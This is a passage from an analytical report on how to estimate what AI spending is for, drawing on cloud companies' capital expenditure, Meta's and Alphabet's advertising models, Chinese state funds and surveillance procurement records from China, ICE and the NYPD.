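Revenue is harder to fake, and companies with audited accounts have to report at least the total. But the rule gives no weight to people who use a product for free, and it can be badly wrong when one line of business pays for another. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts Meta's advertising revenue at $63.1 billion out of $64.6 billion in the third quarter. Allocating Meta's capital expenditure in proportion to revenue would assign 98 per cent of it to advertising, but Meta attributes the growth in that spending to both its core business and Meta Superintelligence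 Labs, its unit for developing advanced models.

Compute comes closest to measuring what the machines do. But it measures volume, so a police force that scans thousands of hours of footage of empty streets counts for more than a laboratory that gets a valuable answer in ten minutes. Also, few outsiders can see the data.

Funders' intent is the hardest of the four to establish. Many investors want a return and don't mind where it comes from. Such investors supplied half the money in the invented company.

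### The cloud companies' capital expenditure

The largest sums in AI are the capital expenditure of a few listed companies, and deal databases leave this spending out. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the latest quarterly figures from the companies' results. The middle column of the table shows what they spent between July and September 2026, and the right-hand column shows what they plan to spend in the whole year.

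| Company | Spent, third quarter of 2026 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three figures. Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, but its plan covers only cash spending.

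These four companies spent about three-fifths as much in three months as all private AI companies raised in the whole of 2025. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would have to spend at least another $205 billion by the end of December to meet their plans. Alphabet would have to spend $63 to $73 billion of that, well above what it spent in its record third quarter.

Alphabet has also committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Fitzgerald says it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. These commitments cover computing capacity, inventory and energy over several years. Adding them to capital expenditure would count much of the equipment twice, because it also becomes capital expenditure when it arrives.

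Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, but the plan includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Fitzgerald puts the cloud division's capital expenditure at $51.1 billion in the third quarter, roughly two-thirds of the company's total.

Another way to estimate the AI part of Amazon's capital spending is to count only the increase from one year to the next. Its purchases of property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2026 were $94.8 billion higher than in the previous twelve, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), and Amazon attributes the rise primarily to AI. This estimate would leave out the AI equipment that Amazon was already buying a year earlier, and would include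 any part of the rise spent on warehouses.

The companies' own reports can also be used to check other people's totals. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gives capital expenditure of $91.4 billion for 2025, but Stanford HAI writes that Google reported more than $150 billion. Annualising the fourth quarter's $27.9 billion doesn't explain the difference, since that gives only $112 billion. The axis of Stanford HAI's accompanying chart runs to 2026, so someone may have mistaken a forecast for a result. The error is at least $59 billion, more than the medical, pharmaceutical, biotech, defence, drone and advertising fields together raised from private investors.

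Alphabet reported that about 60 per cent of its 2025 spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40 per cent on data centres and networking. Ashkenazi said the AI computing that the company planned to buy in 2026 was for model development at Google DeepMind, its research laboratory; better services for users and higher returns for advertisers; demand from cloud customers; and newer businesses such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. She gave no amount for any of these purposes.

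Alphabet must know some of these amounts, because Ashkenazi told investors that it estimates the return on each need for investment and allocates capital across the organisation accordingly. Publishing that allocation would help, but it would not fully show which uses the money supports, because the divisions share models as well as machines. Alphabet uses its Gemini models to match advertisements to searches, and it sells access to them to businesses such as Airbus and OpenEvidence, which runs a search tool for doctors. The money spent on developing Gemini supports all of these uses.

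The source of the money has become less clear as well. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 121 per cent of the cash its operations generated, as Rijo reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. When a company funds data centres from its own profits, an analyst can at least ask what its managers want from them. Lenders want their interest and care little whether an advertiser or a chemist uses the servers.

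### What the laboratories' computing is for

Much of the cloud companies' equipment works for the AI laboratories that rent it. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which Stanford HAI publishes, divide the laboratories' compute spending between research, which includes developing new models, and inference, which means running finished models for users:

| Laboratory | Research and development | Serving users | Total compute spending |
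|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $8.3 billion | $8.0 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |

A log of computing time by task could cover only the cost of serving users, so it could assign at most 49 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending and 40 per cent of Anthropic's to particular uses.

Customer logs cannot show how to divide research costs among uses, because the same model may later write advertisements and check proteins, and some experiments produce nothing that anyone uses. The usual solution would be to divide research costs in proportion to each use's serving costs. If advertising accounted for 10 per cent of OpenAI's serving costs, or $800 million, this method would also assign it 10 per cent of research costs, or $830 million.

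The proportional rule assumes that all uses benefit equally from research, which may not be true. A laboratory might spend most of its research budget on making a model better at mathematics and programming, while most of its users want help with emails. The rule would then count research spending that did little for email as investment in email, and would understate the laboratory's investment in mathematics.

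### The missing Chinese money

Quid's field shares mainly describe American start-ups, because the United States accounted for 83 per cent of private AI investment in 2025, 23 times as much as China. That ratio reflects how the two countries finance companies more than how much AI each is building.

In China, much of the capital for new companies comes from government guidance funds, which Quid's private investment figures leave out. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, with about a fifth ($184 billion) going to AI companies.

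That is more than the $131.8 billion in private AI investment that Quid records for China from 2013 to 2025. American companies raised $757.3 billion over the same years, 5.7 times the Chinese total. Adding the guidance funds to the Chinese side would reduce the ratio to 2.4.

The second ratio is only a rough correction. The guidance fund estimate starts 13 years earlier than Quid's figures and stops two years sooner, and it may use a different definition of an AI company. A few deals may appear in both totals where a state fund and private investors backed the same firm. The comparison also adds public money for China and none for the United States. Stanford HAI describes the $184 billion as "deployed" in one place and "allocated" to AI companies in another, which might mean that some of it had not yet been paid out.

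In March 2025 China pledged more state money for AI and other advanced technologies, through a $138 billion venture fund. Stanford HAI does not report how much of the fund is for AI.

It also does not break down the $184 billion by field. If the guidance funds had favoured, say, chips or street cameras, a worldwide breakdown that included their investments would differ from Quid's. The sum is large enough to matter, at 27 times what defence and drone start-ups worldwide raised from private investors in 2025, although it built up over 24 years.

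## Advertising spending inside the large platforms

Deal databases miss most of the money spent on advertising AI because the biggest spenders build their systems in-house. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops a model that predicts which ads people will click, it pays the engineers and buys the processors itself, so there is no deal to record. Google, Amazon and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, do the same.

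The $2.5 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI reports for marketing and digital advertising in 2025 covers only start-ups and other private firms. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 14 times as large, although only part of it was for advertising. Meta and Google publish their advertising revenue but not the cost of the AI that helps to earn it. Amazon also publishes its advertising revenue, but its equipment serves its shop and cloud customers as well. ByteDance, a private company, discloses much less.

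### How a platform chooses an ad

When someone scrolls through Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose an ad for each space from tens of millions of candidates. A model called Andromeda cuts these to several thousand that might suit the person, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. Slower, more accurate ranking models then estimate the probability that the person will click on each remaining ad or go on to buy something. Advertisers call a purchase, sign-up or app installation a conversion.

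An auction combines the predictions with what advertisers have offered to pay. In its simplest form:

expected value = bid × predicted probability

The platform shows the ad with the highest expected value. Suppose three advertisers want the same space:

| Ad | Bid | Predicted probability | Expected value of 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $20 per sale | 0.5% | $100 |
| Bank account | $60 per new customer | 0.1% | $60 |
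| Mobile game | $2 per installation | 2% | $40 |

The shoe shop wins, although the bank bid three times as much per customer. But suppose the people seeing the ad bought running shoes yesterday, so the true probability of another sale is only 0.1 per cent. A thousand showings of the shoe ad then bring in $20, while the bank's ad would have brought in $60. A model that took yesterday's purchases into account would earn the platform an extra $40 from the same bids and space.

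In real auctions, platforms usually adjust the score for the quality of the ad, and the winner often pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Platforms still tend to earn more when their predictions improve.

A small improvement in ad performance is worth a lot to a large platform. Meta's advertising revenue was $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), or about $252 billion a year at that rate. If a new model produced 1 per cent more conversions from the same number of ads, and advertisers paid the same price per conversion, Meta would gain about $2.5 billion a year. Private investors put that much into the whole marketing and advertising category in 2025. The real gain might be smaller, because advertisers with fixed budgets could get more sales without spending more.

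Similar models rank the posts in the feed that are not ads, by predicting whether a person will watch, share or reply to each one. Better predictions keep people in the app for longer, which creates more space to sell. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, reported that the company had shown 14 per cent more ads than a year earlier, partly because more people were using its apps and using them more. A count of advertising AI that excludes feed ranking therefore omits some of what produces the revenue, though feed ranking also finds people videos they want to watch.

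### Meta's larger models and their reported gains

Meta has replaced its separate prediction systems for Facebook, Instagram and Reels, its short-video format, with one large model called the Generative Ads Model, or GEM (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*). GEM learns from people's behaviour across all the apps. Meta then uses it to train the hundreds of smaller models that pick ads in real time, presumably because running GEM for every ad space would be too slow and expensive.

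The company is also adding large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to the process. Its Meta Generative Recommender predicts the best match from the content of the ads and the person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Li said that early pilots using language models to infer preferences had raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1 per cent.

The table lists gains that Meta has announced since mid-2025. The sources are Rijo, the earnings call and PPC Land, the marketing news site Rijo writes for.

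| Announced | Change | Gain reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | New ad recommendation model | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook |
| January 2026 | Twice as many processors for training GEM, and a new design | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| First quarter of 2026 | Wider use of another large model, the Adaptive Ranking Model | 1.6% higher conversion rate outside Meta's apps |
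| July 2026 | GEM combined with new models of users' interests | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| October 2026 | GEM across all apps | 12% higher click rate and 18.9% more conversions |

Meta made all these measurements itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them. Rijo points out that the October announcement omits the baseline, the period and the method, so the 18.9 per cent could come from live experiments or from tests on stored data. In the same announcement, Meta credits GEM with a 5.8 per cent gain on Facebook over the past year for "targeted users", a group it does not define. That is hard to reconcile with the 15.7 per cent reported for Facebook in July, unless the two figures measure different things. Trade reporters also disagree about which model produced the July 2025 gains. Rijo lists them among Meta's disclosures about GEM, while AdExchanger credits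 Andromeda.

EconoTimes reports that advertisers who followed the advice of Meta's AI business assistant got nearly 5 per cent more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and raised their spending by 9 per cent compared with similar businesses that did not. This comparison also has a self-selection problem, because businesses that take advice may be the ones that work hardest on their campaigns.

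Ad prices provide a partial check, because advertisers have little reason to keep paying more for ads that sell no better. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's average price per ad was 14 per cent higher than a year earlier. If better prediction explained the whole rise, it would have been worth about $7.7 billion that quarter. It probably explains only part of the rise, since Li attributed the previous quarter's increase to economic conditions and exchange rates as well as to better ad performance. But the $7.7 billion excludes the value of the extra advertising space that better feeds create. Meta did not specify how much of its revenue growth came from AI.

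### Estimates from revenue

The revenue rule divides spending in proportion to what customers pay, which gives a rough estimate of the cost of advertising AI. The table applies this rule to capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's total revenue comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its advertising revenue comes from Rijo's *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (2026).

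| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $64.6 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $63.1 billion | About $82 billion |
| Advertising's share | 98% | 64% |
| Capital expenditure | $34.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure assigned to advertising | $34.1 billion | $33.0 billion |

The method gives an estimate of $67 billion for the two companies' spending on advertising equipment over three months, which is almost certainly too high. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew by 103 per cent over the year and its advertising revenue by only 10.5 per cent, so much of the new equipment is probably for cloud customers. Advertising contributed about 31 per cent of Alphabet's revenue growth, so allocating the company's capital expenditure by share of growth instead of share of total revenue would assign about $16 billion to advertising, half as much as the method does.

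For Meta, total revenue and revenue growth give almost the same result, because advertising supplies nearly all of both. Either way, the rule does not account for Meta's heavy spending on products that do not yet earn much.

Meta's reported advertising revenue also omits some advertising. Businesses pay to send promotional messages on WhatsApp, and Li said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that most of these messages now pass through a system that factors in how likely a person is to read or respond to them. An ad model does something similar, but Meta records the income as "other revenue". The omission is small, since that whole category came to $1 billion across Meta's apps in the second quarter.

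Revenue from ads bought through Advantage+, Meta's automated campaign tools, reached an annual rate of over $75 billion in the second quarter. The figure does not measure Meta's spending on the tools, which could cost a small fraction of that to build and run.

### What the computers are doing

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts how the company divides its compute, but gave no percentages. He said a substantial part is for training the models Meta needs to rank among the leading laboratories. The rest goes to improving the existing business, including ads and feeds, and to newer products such as assistants, business agents and tools for programmers. Meta was also considering selling computing capacity directly.

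Zuckerberg's answer rules out the 98 per cent suggested by revenue, but it fits a wide range of lower shares. Suppose Meta spends $140 billion on capital equipment in 2026, the middle of its forecast range, and all of it goes on compute. If training general models takes 30 per cent, and ads and feeds take two-thirds of the rest, ads and feeds account for about $65 billion. If training takes 60 per cent, and ads and feeds take one-third of the rest, they account for about $19 billion.

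Meta has also left part of the division undecided. Li said the company was already preparing data centres and networks for 2028 and later, but would decide on servers nearer the time.

Direct measurements of computing work would be better evidence, but the published ones are old. Around 2020, Facebook's engineers reported that recommendation models, which rank posts and products as well as ads, took roughly four-fifths of the AI inference work in the company's data centres. Google's engineers later reported that in October 2022, recommendation models and similar networks took about a quarter of the training work on one generation of the company's own AI chips, while transformers, the design behind today's language models, took more than half. The two figures come from different companies and measure different kinds of work, so they do not show that the share taken by recommendation models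 fell. Both predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, and neither company appears to have published a comparable figure for 2026.

Meta's disclosures about GEM suggest that training advertising models costs little compared with its total spending. Rijo reports that the company trained GEM on thousands of processors. At the $2 an hour used in the earlier example, running 9,000 processors all year would cost about $158 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of $140 billion. Failed experiments and other models would add to that, but training GEM itself can hardly account for much of Meta's capital expenditure.

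Running the models is probably the larger cost. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day. If each person triggered only ten ad selections, and ranking models scored 2,000 candidates each time, Meta would need 72 trillion predictions a day. Each prediction has to cost very little, so a platform that can spend slightly more on computing per prediction can use a better model. Platforms can therefore use an almost unlimited number of processors for advertising, provided that the extra revenue covers the cost.

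Newer systems make the work harder to classify. A language model now analyses every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels for features such as topic and tone, and Meta can use the results to rank posts and enforce its content rules. Li also described a planned single model that would generate a description of what to show a person next, which Meta could match to either a post or an ad. If Meta builds it, even a perfect log of computing time would record the work for posts and ads as one entry.

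### Advertising in chatbots

Subscriptions and investors used to cover the cost of chatbots. Google began testing ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in 2025. In October 2026, it announced that it would bring them to ten more markets. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans.

A chatbot answer has less room for ads than a page of search results. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) links the slower growth in Google's advertising revenue to AI Mode taking space from search ads. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was driving the fastest growth in searches in five years. Both could be true if people search more often but see fewer ads each time. Google's advertising business has kept growing so far. Rijo reports that paid clicks rose by 8 per cent in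 the third quarter, compared with 11 per cent over the first nine months, and that the price per click rose by 4 per cent.

Meta has mentioned subscriptions and fees on purchases as other ways it might earn money from its chatbots. EconoTimes reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's Muse personal agents in the first six weeks, and that shopping was their most common use. Like advertising, a fee on purchases would give the company an interest in what the agent recommends.

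Ads also complicate the accounting for chatbots. Suppose a free answer costs half a cent to generate, and choosing an ad to show beside it costs a hundredth of a cent. Advertising accounts for about 2 per cent of the total if costs are classified by what the computers do, but all of it if they are classified by who pays. The answer might be about homework or a rash, and the computers would have generated it the same way without the ad.

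### AI for advertising and AI paid for by advertising

The same distinction applies to whole companies. Suppose a platform earns all its income from ads and spends $40 billion on AI in a year: $8 billion on ad models, $12 billion on feed ranking and $20 billion on a general model. Advertising AI is 20 per cent of that spending, or 50 per cent if feed ranking counts, while advertising revenue pays for 100 per cent. Either of the first two figures can be used to measure how much effort goes into selling things. The 100 per cent figure shows only how much the platform's AI depends on the advertising business.

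Meta resembles this invented company, although it has begun to borrow. Nearly all its revenue comes from ads, and Li called operating cash flow "the primary pillar" of its financing. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's free cash flow, or operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was minus $2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its operations generated about $32.8 billion, which covered 94 per cent of its capital expenditure of about $34.9 billion. A year earlier, they had generated about $30 billion and capital expenditure was only $19.4 billion. Capital expenditure therefore rose by 80 per cent over the year, while operating cash flow rose by 9 per cent.

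Lenders and partners are making up part of the difference. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter and bought back no stock, after buying back more than $10 billion a year earlier. Meta has also formed a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to build a data centre in Texas. Gerut adds that Meta plans to move money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI and to create a new class of stock.

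Alphabet depends less on advertising. Its cloud division earned $11.1 billion of the company's $40.6 billion operating income in the third quarter, and advertising's share of revenue fell from about 73 to 64 per cent in a year. Both companies can still spend advertising profits on general models that don't yet pay for themselves, while a start-up would need investors' money to do so. A slump in advertising could therefore slow work on a model for programming or mathematics, even if no advertiser used it.

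Some of the spending on general models also supports advertising. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for creating ads, and the company has added its general image model, Muse Image, to those tools.

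## Surveillance spending and its missing records

Meta and Alphabet publish their advertising revenue, which allows a rough estimate of what they spend on the AI behind it. There is no such figure for surveillance, partly because buyers record the spending under different budgets. Police forces count cameras as policing, and border agencies count watchtowers as border control. City governments buy similar equipment for "smart city" programmes, shops buy it to catch thieves, and armies use the defence budget to pay for intelligence systems such as Project Maven, which analyses drone footage. Some of the spending is also secret. The US government publishes a yearly total for its intelligence agencies, but not a list of what they buy.

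Researchers who want a figure have to build it from individual contracts, after deciding which buyers, suppliers or products count as surveillance.

### One camera network under six rules

In California, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned that new proposals would put the city police's licence-plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on a single platform run by the company Flock Safety. Many cities are buying such combined systems, which are hard to classify.

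Suppose a city's digital management office pays $12 million for a camera network. Cameras, poles and storage cost $10 million, and analysis software costs $2 million. The contract is titled "traffic management equipment", and the supplier also sells facial recognition. The software counts cars and spots crashes, but police also use it to search for faces and number plates, which takes up a quarter of its running time.

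| Rule | Counted as surveillance |
|---|---|
| Go by the contract's title | $0 |
| Count only purchases by the police | $0 |
| Count everything a city office buys from a facial recognition company | $12 million |
| Count the whole contract if any part of it can identify people | $12 million |
| Count only the AI software | $2 million |
| Count the police share of running time | $3 million |

Applying the last two rules together gives $500,000.

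Real projects can combine surveillance with other uses. According to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, a feasibility study in Shawan county, in China's Xinjiang region, concluded that officials could save money by mounting street lights on the camera posts, and that the posts could also carry LED screens for advertisements.

### Chinese contracts

Chinese law requires agencies to publish their bids, but *China's expanding surveillance state* (The New York Times, 2022) reports that the documents are scattered across web pages that are hard to search, and that officials often take them down without notice. Two groups of researchers have still built large datasets from them.

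In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether political unrest leads to purchases of AI and whether those purchases lead to innovation. They searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, taken from a finance ministry database, for those won by 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial recognition AI. Public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts they found (81 per cent), and other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had signed 6,557.

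That share depends on a broad definition of public security, which covers police departments, border control and national surveillance projects, but also "smart city" and digital urban management offices. The $12 million network in the example would count in full. The list of companies also includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may be for ordinary cameras.

The number of contracts is also a poor guide to spending, because a contract for a large system counts the same as an order for a few cameras. One of the 28,023 contracts is a police order in Heilongjiang province for a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

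ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society, searched procurement notices by keyword instead of by company. Its researchers collected 76,375 notices posted between June 2004 and May 2020 that contained a term related to surveillance, such as "facial recognition camera", and named a buyer responsible for monitoring the public. Only 22,061 of the notices announced a winning bidder.

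From the full set of procurement notices, ChinaFile calculated that agencies had spent more than 14.3 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion) on purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, a national video surveillance campaign. Notices for facial recognition came to 8.6 billion renminbi (about $1.3 billion). Some notices fall under both headings, so adding the two sums would double-count them. Because the sums come from procurement notices, they are closer to contract values than to payments, although ChinaFile calls them spending.

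These figures are probably too low. Only 176 of the notices came from Xinjiang, although the region was building up surveillance especially intensely. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after news reports about them. One notice from Shawan listed a budget of zero, but its attachments showed that a public-private partnership would pay an estimated 105.1 million renminbi.

Other errors push the figures up. One purchase can produce an announcement, an amendment and an award notice, so it may be counted more than once. The search term *ping'an*, which is part of the Chinese name for "Safe Cities" projects, also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. ChinaFile used narrower terms for its budget comparisons to reduce this problem.

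Comparisons of surveillance spending between places also need to account for population and for which levels of government the figures cover. In 2018 the Beijing district of Fengtai, with about 2 million people, spent 127 million renminbi on surveillance, or about 64 per resident. The city of Zhoukou spent more in total, 270 million renminbi, but only about 25 per resident because it has about 11 million people. Zhoukou's surveillance spending was almost as large as its education budget, but that budget probably covers only one level of government, since little more than 25 renminbi per resident could hardly have paid for all of the city's schools.

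### American immigration contracts

US federal agencies publish most of their contracts in searchable databases, but those databases have no category for surveillance. American Dragnet, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's law school, therefore had to identify it in 40,715 contracts signed by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. The researchers compiled a list of known suppliers, read thousands of awards and trained a model to flag contracts they had missed. They then checked each flagged contract by hand and sorted the results into six functions, including location tracking, biometrics and data analysis.

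ICE committed about $2.8 billion to surveillance between 2008 and 2021, or roughly $200 million a year. The figure counts obligations because the researchers had no access to ICE's actual payments. They left out a purchase of "scanners" because the supplier sold both fingerprint and image scanners, but they counted a whole award as surveillance if any transaction under it probably was.

*The Tech Behind ICE*, a report by three advocacy groups, has more recent figures on contracts that ICE and its sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), signed with 11 companies the groups consider surveillance suppliers. According to a Guardian article excerpted in beSpacific's *Report sheds light on ICE’s booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools* (2026), awards to these companies doubled to just over $310 million in 2025 and had already reached $513 million for 2026 when the report came out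 in June. Most of the recent growth came from awards to Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes border towers, drones and sensors.

The rise in spending is too large to dismiss, but the total depends on which companies are counted. In 2013 the 11 companies received less than $50 million from the two agencies combined. The Georgetown researchers' average for ICE alone was four times as much, so the list of 11 probably omits many older suppliers.

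Palantir's agreement with ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, shows how far apart the figures for a single deal can be. The contract database HigherGov (2026) gave these values in late May 2026, three months after the agreement began:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Obligated so far | $104.9 million |
| Potential value of the orders placed | $186.2 million |
| Contract ceiling over five years | $1 billion |

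A headline about a billion-dollar surveillance deal would overstate the legal commitment almost tenfold. One ICE order, worth $86.3 million and fully obligated, makes up most of the first row. HigherGov lists the order under codes for software, and the order's official description mentions "enforcement case management", so a search for "surveillance" or "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

The digital rights group EFF lists many smaller ICE contracts, most signed or renewed in 2025, but does not separate the money committed under each contract from the maximum the contract allows.

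| Company | What ICE gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | A system that joins records from many databases | $30 million |
| Cellebrite | Tools to unlock phones and copy their contents | $11 million |
| Clearview AI | Facial recognition | $10 million |
| A Thomson Reuters subsidiary | Licence-plate records | $6 million |
| Pen Link | Phone locations and social media profiles | $5 million |
| Fivecast | Automated analysis of social media | $4.2 million |
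| Magnet Forensics | Tools to unlock phones | $3 million |
| Paragon | Spyware that reads encrypted messages | $2 million |

These contracts total $71 million, and not all of it is for AI. Unlocking a phone, for instance, mostly means finding flaws in its security. EFF also points out that ICE's 2025 budget of $28.7 billion is ten times what the agency spent on surveillance from 2008 to 2021, but that budget pays for the whole agency, and the listed contracts amount to a quarter of 1 per cent of it.

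The low prices partly reflect who paid to build the systems, as with the weather app's location records. Clearview sells access to a product it already has, and Pen Link's location tool uses data that brokers had already gathered from phones. However, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a December 2025 Politico report that ICE was looking to spend more than $300 million on surveillance technology. That figure is intended spending, not obligated funds.

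Spending on general suppliers is harder to classify as surveillance. WIRED's *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP* reports that ICE has paid or promised Palantir about $121.9 million since the start of 2023. Over the same period, ICE spent more than that on Microsoft and Amazon combined, buying products worth at least $94 million from Microsoft and $51 million from Amazon. Some of that money presumably went on email and spreadsheets, and some on storing and analysing records about migrants. Buying through resellers can also hide suppliers' names. The Georgetown researchers found a purchase of Amazon's cloud services for a Homeland Security biometric database under a contract with another company.

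Agencies may also pay for data and software separately. 404 Media reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that ICE plans to buy more personal records from LexisNexis, a data broker, for use in a Palantir system. Counting only spending on AI software would leave out the cost of the records the software needs to work.

### City police and free access

Some agencies use surveillance systems they have no contract for. Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026). ICE is not a customer, but it asks local police to search Flock's license plate records for it. State and local police ran more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies, according to a 404 Media count cited by The Journalist's Resource (2026). City taxpayers paid for the cameras, and the searches added nothing to ICE's recorded spending on surveillance.

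Cities also get equipment through federal grants, free trials and private donations, according to EFF's advice to local governments. The University of Michigan's technology policy programme (STPP, 2026) reports sightings of ICE agents wearing Meta's AI glasses. If the agents bought the glasses themselves from shops, the money is part of Meta's consumer sales.

Secret budgets leave larger gaps in the record. From 2007 to 2020, New York's police department used a "special expense" budget that hid certain purchases from the public. The first documents released under a court order include agreements for phone tracking, facial recognition and iris scanning, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Launches Public Webpage on NYPD’s Secretive Surveillance Tech Contracts* (2025). The society's *NYPD Has Spent $3 Billion in Secret Surveillance Contracts* puts the hidden contracts at nearly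 $3 billion, over $2.5 billion more than previously reported. Over $400 million of that went on the Domain Awareness System, which collects tens of thousands of camera feeds. The society and its partner describe the whole $3 billion as spending on surveillance equipment, but it is unclear how much of it paid for AI.

New York's earlier total was therefore too low by a factor of about six or more, even though its police department is one of the most closely watched in the world. Figures for less scrutinised forces could be just as far off.

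A tally of contracts for a single technology can also miss growth in others. Police in Milwaukee backed away from facial recognition amid public criticism, but the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service found that the department had acquired more cameras and license plate readers in recent years and was spending more on them.

### Other countries and market forecasts

The widest survey of AI surveillance outside China and the United States is still *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined. Of these, 64 used facial recognition, 56 used smart city platforms and 52 used smart policing.

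The survey shows how widely the technology had spread, but not how much each country spent on it. A country with one pilot project counts as much as one with cameras on every street. The survey's bibliography, which Beraja and colleagues used to trace exports, has about 1,300 entries, including company publicity such as a Huawei case study of a "safe city" in Laos. A supplier's case study is good evidence of a sale but weak evidence that the system works or that anyone still uses it. The survey also predates the current generation of AI, so its count of 75 countries is best read as an old minimum.

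Market-research firms publish worldwide totals in dollars, which the public records lack. They sell reports on markets such as "AI in video surveillance", usually with a forecast several years ahead. The free summary tends to give the total and the growth rate but not the underlying data. One firm may count only software, while another includes cameras, installation and household doorbells. Many buyers of these reports are suppliers and investors, who have reason to welcome a high figure.

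Differences in the assumed growth rate also compound. After eight years, a $10 billion market reaches $31 billion if it grows by 15 per cent a year and $60 billion if it grows by 25 per cent. Car sales forecasts can be checked against vehicle registrations, but there is no official count of surveillance sales, so a bad forecast may never be exposed. These totals might help an investor compare product lines, but they are too weak to support a claim about surveillance's share of AI investment.

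### Computer-vision papers and the patents that cite them

Research papers provide evidence about what scientists work on, so they bear more directly on Ben Goertzel's original claim about selling and spying than any budget does. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, a 2025 study in Nature by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, William Agnew and colleagues, looked at the field that teaches computers to interpret images.

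Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading meeting in the field, from 1990 to 2020. The papers were matched to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Patents cite earlier work to show what was already known, so a citation may mean that the invention builds on the paper, or only that the paper covers similar ground.

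The researchers read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents themselves and found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. This included data about bodies and faces, people's everyday activities, such as shopping, and the spaces people use, such as homes, streets and offices. With samples of 100, the margin of error is about six or seven percentage points.

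404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* covers an earlier version of the study, in which Kalluri and her co-authors say that 68 per cent of the sampled documents specifically enabled the extraction of data about human bodies and body parts. Only 1 per cent stated that they dealt solely with things other than humans. They also found that many papers call people "objects", so a reader skimming a paper on "object detection" might not realise that the objects are pedestrians.

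Tens of thousands of documents were too many to read by hand, so the team searched the rest for a list of words it associated with surveillance. By this measure, the number of papers that led to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most.

The fivefold rise is a weaker result than the shares, because the conference accepted several times as many papers a year in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The number would have grown even if researchers' interests had stayed the same. According to 404 Media, the 100 patents were ones that cited the 100 papers, so the 90 per cent figure may not apply to papers that no patent cited.

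Like the patent-based coefficients in the national estimates, these counts do not measure spending, because a paper that costs one student's salary counts as much as one that takes the work of a company's whole laboratory.

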